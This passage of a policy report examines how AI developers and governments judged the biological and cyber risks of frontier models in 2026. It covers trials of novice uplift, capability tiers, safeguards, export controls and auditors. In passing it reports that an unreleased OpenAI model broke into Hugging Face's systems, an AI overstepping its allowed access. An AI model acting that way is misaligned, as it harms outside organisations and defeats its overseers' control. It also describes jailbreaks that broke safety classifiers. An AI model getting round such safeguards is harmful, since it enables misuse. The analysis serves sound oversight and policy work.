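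Every Claude model that Anthropic tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward also beat the specialised model, so that result does little to distinguish Mythos 5. Mythos 5 stood out more for staying accurate when the testers gave it potentially misleading training data. Shell assembly is the simplest trait of this virus to predict, so success at it is only an early sign of the ability to design viruses. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its pre-launch tests would work.

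### Trials with novices

The best evidence on practical laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, whereas this one had 153, mostly undergraduates, who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The tasks together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants tried to produce the same harmless type of virus as in the shell test.

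Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no benefit on its main measure, but it was unlikely to detect one because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

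Other results leaned in favour of AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI lowering the success rate somewhat or more than doubling it.

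The models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Yet some of the same models had done very well on written tests. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. AI seems to give novices knowledge more easily than practical skill.

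The Active Site trial doesn't settle how much Fable 5 or its successors could help. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, and the newest, Opus 4.1, arrived four days before the end. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. AI might help more if the model made fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, or if the user knew when to doubt it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also included only novices, while Anthropic is more worried about what Mythos 5 could do for experts.

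The trial is still a reason to be cautious about the newer evidence, most of which comes from written plans and computer tests. Anthropic gives less weight to its own impressive test scores partly because AI tends to do worse in real settings.

### How biology differs from cyberattacks

A hacker who gets a working exploit from a model can use it within minutes, but someone who gets a plan for a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Active Site gave its participants the laboratory and materials, but most still failed at the core tasks. The physical work also gives a developer more time to notice misuse and fix a jailbreak before anyone is harmed.

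Biological uplift is also much harder to measure than cyber uplift. The AI Security Institute can let a model attack a simulated network and count how often it succeeds, but researchers can't make and release a pathogen to see whether a plan works. They rely on harmless substitutes and expert opinion instead. Estimates of biological uplift are therefore less certain, which is one reason to keep a wider safety margin.

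Successful biological or chemical attacks would probably be rarer than successful cyberattacks, but a single one could be catastrophic. Suppose ten groups each try once to produce a weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If AI raises each group's chance to 3%, that figure rises to about 26%. Even then, there is a 74% chance that none succeeds, so a long period without attacks would be weak evidence that AI had added no risk. Developers can improve their safeguards by learning from many small cyberattacks, but they may not get that opportunity in biology.

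### States and vetted scientists

Classifiers work only against people who use the model through Anthropic's systems. Anthropic concedes that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It doesn't think such states are prioritising this, or that the risk is higher than for other companies' generally available models. In August it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These programmes are the most likely to have the money and experts that Mythos 5 could make more productive, so the safeguards are weakest against some of the attackers who could gain the most.

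Most people affected by the block are legitimate users, and they could lose a lot from it. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, while Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged that the company's most capable public model blocked life-science research. In June the company planned to give a small number of researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, loosens those safeguards rather than removing them. It had enrolled its first participants by September.

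### Later models

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biology safeguards on Fable 5.1. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Experts who had tested both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable overall.

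The fallback model has improved more noticeably. Since August, biology requests blocked by Fable 5 have gone to Opus 5. On an updated version of the virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.55, close to Mythos 5 (0.59) and Mythos 5.1 (0.58). Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable at biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much, but that difference hardly appears in this test.

Fable 5.2, released in November, also passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic reports that on a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, and Opus 5.5, a general release, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Protein design is mostly useful for medicine, so these scores don't measure the ability to make weapons. But they suggest that withholding only the Mythos models would not keep advanced molecular design from the public, and that the safeguards on Opus models matter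 too.

A user whose biology or chemistry request is blocked gets less from GPT-6 Astra than from Fable 5, because Astra has no fallback model. But malicious users can also turn to less protected models, such as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose safeguards FAR.AI broke cheaply. So the biological risk Fable 5 could add depends partly on how much more capable its underlying model is than those two.

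## How do developers and governments decide that the remaining uplift is acceptable?

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided themselves that the uplift left in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra was acceptable. Both companies have written frameworks for identifying models that need stronger safeguards, but neither framework sets a limit on the expected harm that may remain once the safeguards are in place. Government institutes tested some of the models and safeguards with the developers' consent. In June, the US government overruled Anthropic's judgement by using export controls that took Fable 5 offline.

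### Anthropic's two cyber tiers

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, but people still have to guide any large operation. A Tier 2 model can run a whole operation by itself, develop new means of attack and adapt to keep its foothold. The tier helps determine which safeguards Anthropic needs before a broad release.

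Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 in Tier 1, although it had never evaluated a model with stronger overall cyber abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's tests give some support for that placement. Mythos 5 could take over a small simulated network, but the network had weak security and no active defenders. This falls short of running a complete operation against a real organisation.

Tier 1 is still a poor fit for Mythos 5 because it covers known techniques, and Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as capable, had already found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Mythos 5 seems too inventive for Tier 1 but not independent enough for Tier 2, and the framework has no tier in between.

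Anthropic chose to add stronger safeguards to Fable 5 anyway because of the model's test scores. This was the cautious choice, but Anthropic made its most important decision about the model at its own discretion. It can also loosen the extra safeguards at its own discretion, as it did in September when it let the public use the model to search source code for flaws.

Anthropic aims for these safeguards to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can catch attackers before they do harm at scale. It did not set a limit on risk. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold for several days, and whether they did depends on what counts as a break. In the institute's tests, the classifiers failed within hours on single questions, but at launch they still prevented testers from reliably completing long tasks.

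Anthropic's aim also depends on how quickly it notices a successful attacker. Making a jailbreak take a week to find gives little protection if the attacker can use it unnoticed for a month. Anthropic hopes that it and its partners will find major jailbreaks before attackers do, and in June it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It did not say how quickly it expects to detect a jailbreak that nobody reports.

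### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases such a model. For a Critical model, such as Astra, it also needs them during development. It must halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard of safeguards and security.

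When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it built one, but the model came first. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

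OpenAI did slow down after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. OpenAI also paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. This was not a complete halt, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether it broke the rule depends on when it settled on a Critical standard, which is not clear from its announcements. It is also hard to tell how much of the caution came from the framework and how much from the break-in.

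Before OpenAI releases a model, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the planned safeguards and the remaining risk. The group considers the model's abilities, the ways someone could use it to cause severe harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

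The group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Astra, OpenAI specified that the safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. This requirement doesn't set a limit on how likely either outcome can be.

OpenAI's framework contains two baselines. Under the first, OpenAI tracks a danger only if people could not have caused the same harm with existing tools, and it gives the tools of 2021 as an example. A fixed date avoids comparing each model only with the one before it. Under the second, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase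 the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, might count as such a release if OpenAI rated its abilities as High or Critical.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels are not comparable. A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, even if it can't run a whole attack. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires both novelty and full independence. Mythos 5 might therefore be Critical by OpenAI's definition but still be in Anthropic's lower tier. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that such thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate.

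### Government testing

Government institutes can test a model before the public gets it, but a developer does not have to wait for their results. The UK institute had early access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic released Fable 5 before the institute had finished testing them. CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, tested the safeguards before Fable 5 returned in July.

In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. These tests would not show whether Astra's safeguards work. Under its framework, OpenAI seeks outside tests of safeguards only if it decides that a release warrants them and good testers are available.

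President Trump had set out a general US approach on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch. His executive order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in May. That draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

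The order expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement. Its classified tests measure what a model can do, but it contains no procedure for testing safeguards or for deciding that a model is too dangerous to release. This is a serious gap for a public version of a withheld model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a test of the underlying model gives the same result for both and does not show how much of the model's ability the public can access.

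### Commitments and outside auditors

Anthropic made four commitments on 30 June, the day the government lifted the export controls. The first, which partly fills the gap in the order, is to give government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards when a model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The other three are to report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the repaired safeguards for independent testing, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work with other developers towards a voluntary security standard.

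Anthropic apparently decides which models advance the frontier enough to qualify. It published no government tests of Fable 5.1 in September, though officials may have run some.

These commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic made them under pressure, while its main product was off the market. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

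In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines implement a September accord that a news report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls "nonbinding".

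The companies have a date for hiring auditors but none for finishing the audits, and the published list does not give auditors the power to delay a release. An auditor could still make a difference by publishing an unfavourable finding, if the contract allows it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers choose their own thresholds and can revise them.

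| Measure | Does it bind the developer? | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber tiers | Partly, through California law | How to treat a model that falls between the tiers; how much risk may remain |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Partly, through California law | What "sufficiently minimize" means as a probability |
| Early access under the June order | No | What follows if officials think a model is too dangerous |
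| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | No | Which models advance the frontier enough |
| Outside auditors | No | When the audits must finish |
| Export controls of June 2026 | Yes, until the government lifted them | What evidence justified them |

### Restricting a model until its safeguards are shown to hold

US officials who supported the June suspension wanted any Mythos-level model to go through the administration before release. Anthropic took a similar view in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview until it had better safeguards. In June, the officials and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and on what evidence.

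The argument for waiting is that some harm is irreversible. A developer can repair a classifier in weeks, but it can't recover stolen data or an exploit that an attacker has saved. If the safeguards have a serious gap, delaying the launch by a few weeks does far less harm than discovering the gap afterward.

No test can prove that safeguards will hold. A failed search for jailbreaks shows only that they are hard to find, so requiring proof would keep every capable model restricted indefinitely. A restriction also becomes less useful as competitors catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks about five months after Mythos 5's release. These are arguments against an indefinite restriction, but not against a short one with a clear test at the end. Anthropic's restriction in April did not include such a test.

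The commentator thezvi defends Fable 5's strict safeguards by pointing out that the realistic alternative was Claude Opus. A user who falls back to Opus for 5% of requests would otherwise have had it for all of them. This is a good answer to customers who complain about false positives, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who also had Opus before the launch and gain from any successful bypass.

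### Defenders' access

Katie Moussouris and the other signers of the June open letter argue that restrictions can slow down the people who fix software flaws. The cybersecurity professor Peter Swire told Stokel-Walker that banks and other critical infrastructure should scan their own systems with the best AI available. He also thinks the United States harms its own security if its allies can't do the same.

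Defenders benefit from these models. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on live code in critical parts of its systems. The model combined minor flaws and wrote code to check whether an attacker could exploit them. Knowing which flaws are exploitable helps a company decide what to fix first.

But Cloudflare used a restricted model, as Mozilla did for Firefox. Their results are good evidence for giving access to defenders, but not to everyone. A restricted release also gives defenders time to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them before attackers have the same tool. This head start is the best reply to the experts, and it was Anthropic's reason for Project Glasswing.

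The reply works less well for small organisations. A rural hospital, for example, is unlikely to have a security team that can apply for a trusted access programme. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Defenders without special access could lose much of the model's help. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with standard access completed very few of the exploit demonstrations that it could usually complete for vetted defenders.

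Nobody has measured whether such restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers. A fair comparison would estimate the attacks that a restriction prevents and the attacks that succeed because defenders lacked the model. The answer probably differs by task. Searching source code for flaws helps the people who can repair it, while writing a working exploit is more dangerous and less often necessary for a repair. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1 roughly follows this division and gives defenders much of what they asked for in June.

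### Who should judge the safeguards?

A developer earns money from a release and loses customers if it delays, so it has a reason to interpret uncertain evidence as favouring release. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI objects that developers decide alone when to fix the jailbreaks he reports. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called OpenAI's standard for High models "super vague" and said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. On biology, thezvi thinks Mythos 5 has probably reached the level of danger that Anthropic's higher threshold was meant to catch, even if it falls short of the technical definition.

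Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and has proposed federal testing for catastrophic risks and licences for the evaluators. Until such a system exists, the company continues to judge its own releases.

The best argument for letting developers assess their own models is that they know them better than anyone else. OpenAI's own testers found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, while four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Outside assessors can also judge badly. In June, the government suspended a model based on evidence it did not publish, and Anthropic's later tests suggested that weaker models could do the same things.

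This defence shows that developers should do much of the testing, but not that they should also decide whether the results are good enough. An independent judge could use the developer's results and order more tests where those results are weak. It would need skilled staff, published criteria and access to the safeguards. The UK institute has the skill, but it has had little time before launches. The new auditors will have a contract with the developer, and it is too early to know how much access they will get.

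### How much harm is tolerable?

OpenAI's framework defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it attaches no probability to such harm. An attack that would cause $200 billion of damage has an expected loss of $2 billion a year if its annual probability is one in 100, and $20 million if it is one in 10,000. Two people could agree on all the facts about Astra and still disagree about which of these risks is "sufficiently" small.

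The definition also excludes many smaller attacks. Fifty attacks that each cost $1 billion would do $50 billion of damage, but none would be severe by itself. OpenAI says that its safeguards also address lesser harms, but its framework's test for release concerns severe ones. The hacking operations that Anthropic described in September, in which attackers stole data from dozens of organisations, appear to be far below the threshold, so the kind of cyber misuse that people have observed counts for little in OpenAI's formal decision.

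Anthropic hasn't published how much expected harm from Fable 5 it would tolerate either. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer could choose such a limit and estimate, though only roughly, whether the uplift stays below it.

When estimates are this uncertain, the decision depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the best estimate of the added damage is $100 million a year, but anything from $10 million to $1 billion is plausible, and the agreed limit is $300 million. The developer can't release the model yet if it must show that the damage will stay below the limit, but the government can't stop the release if it must show that the damage will exceed it. In June the government acted first and left Anthropic to make the case for Fable 5's return. Under the voluntary arrangements that have followed, a developer can release a model once it is satisfied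 that the remaining uplift is acceptable.
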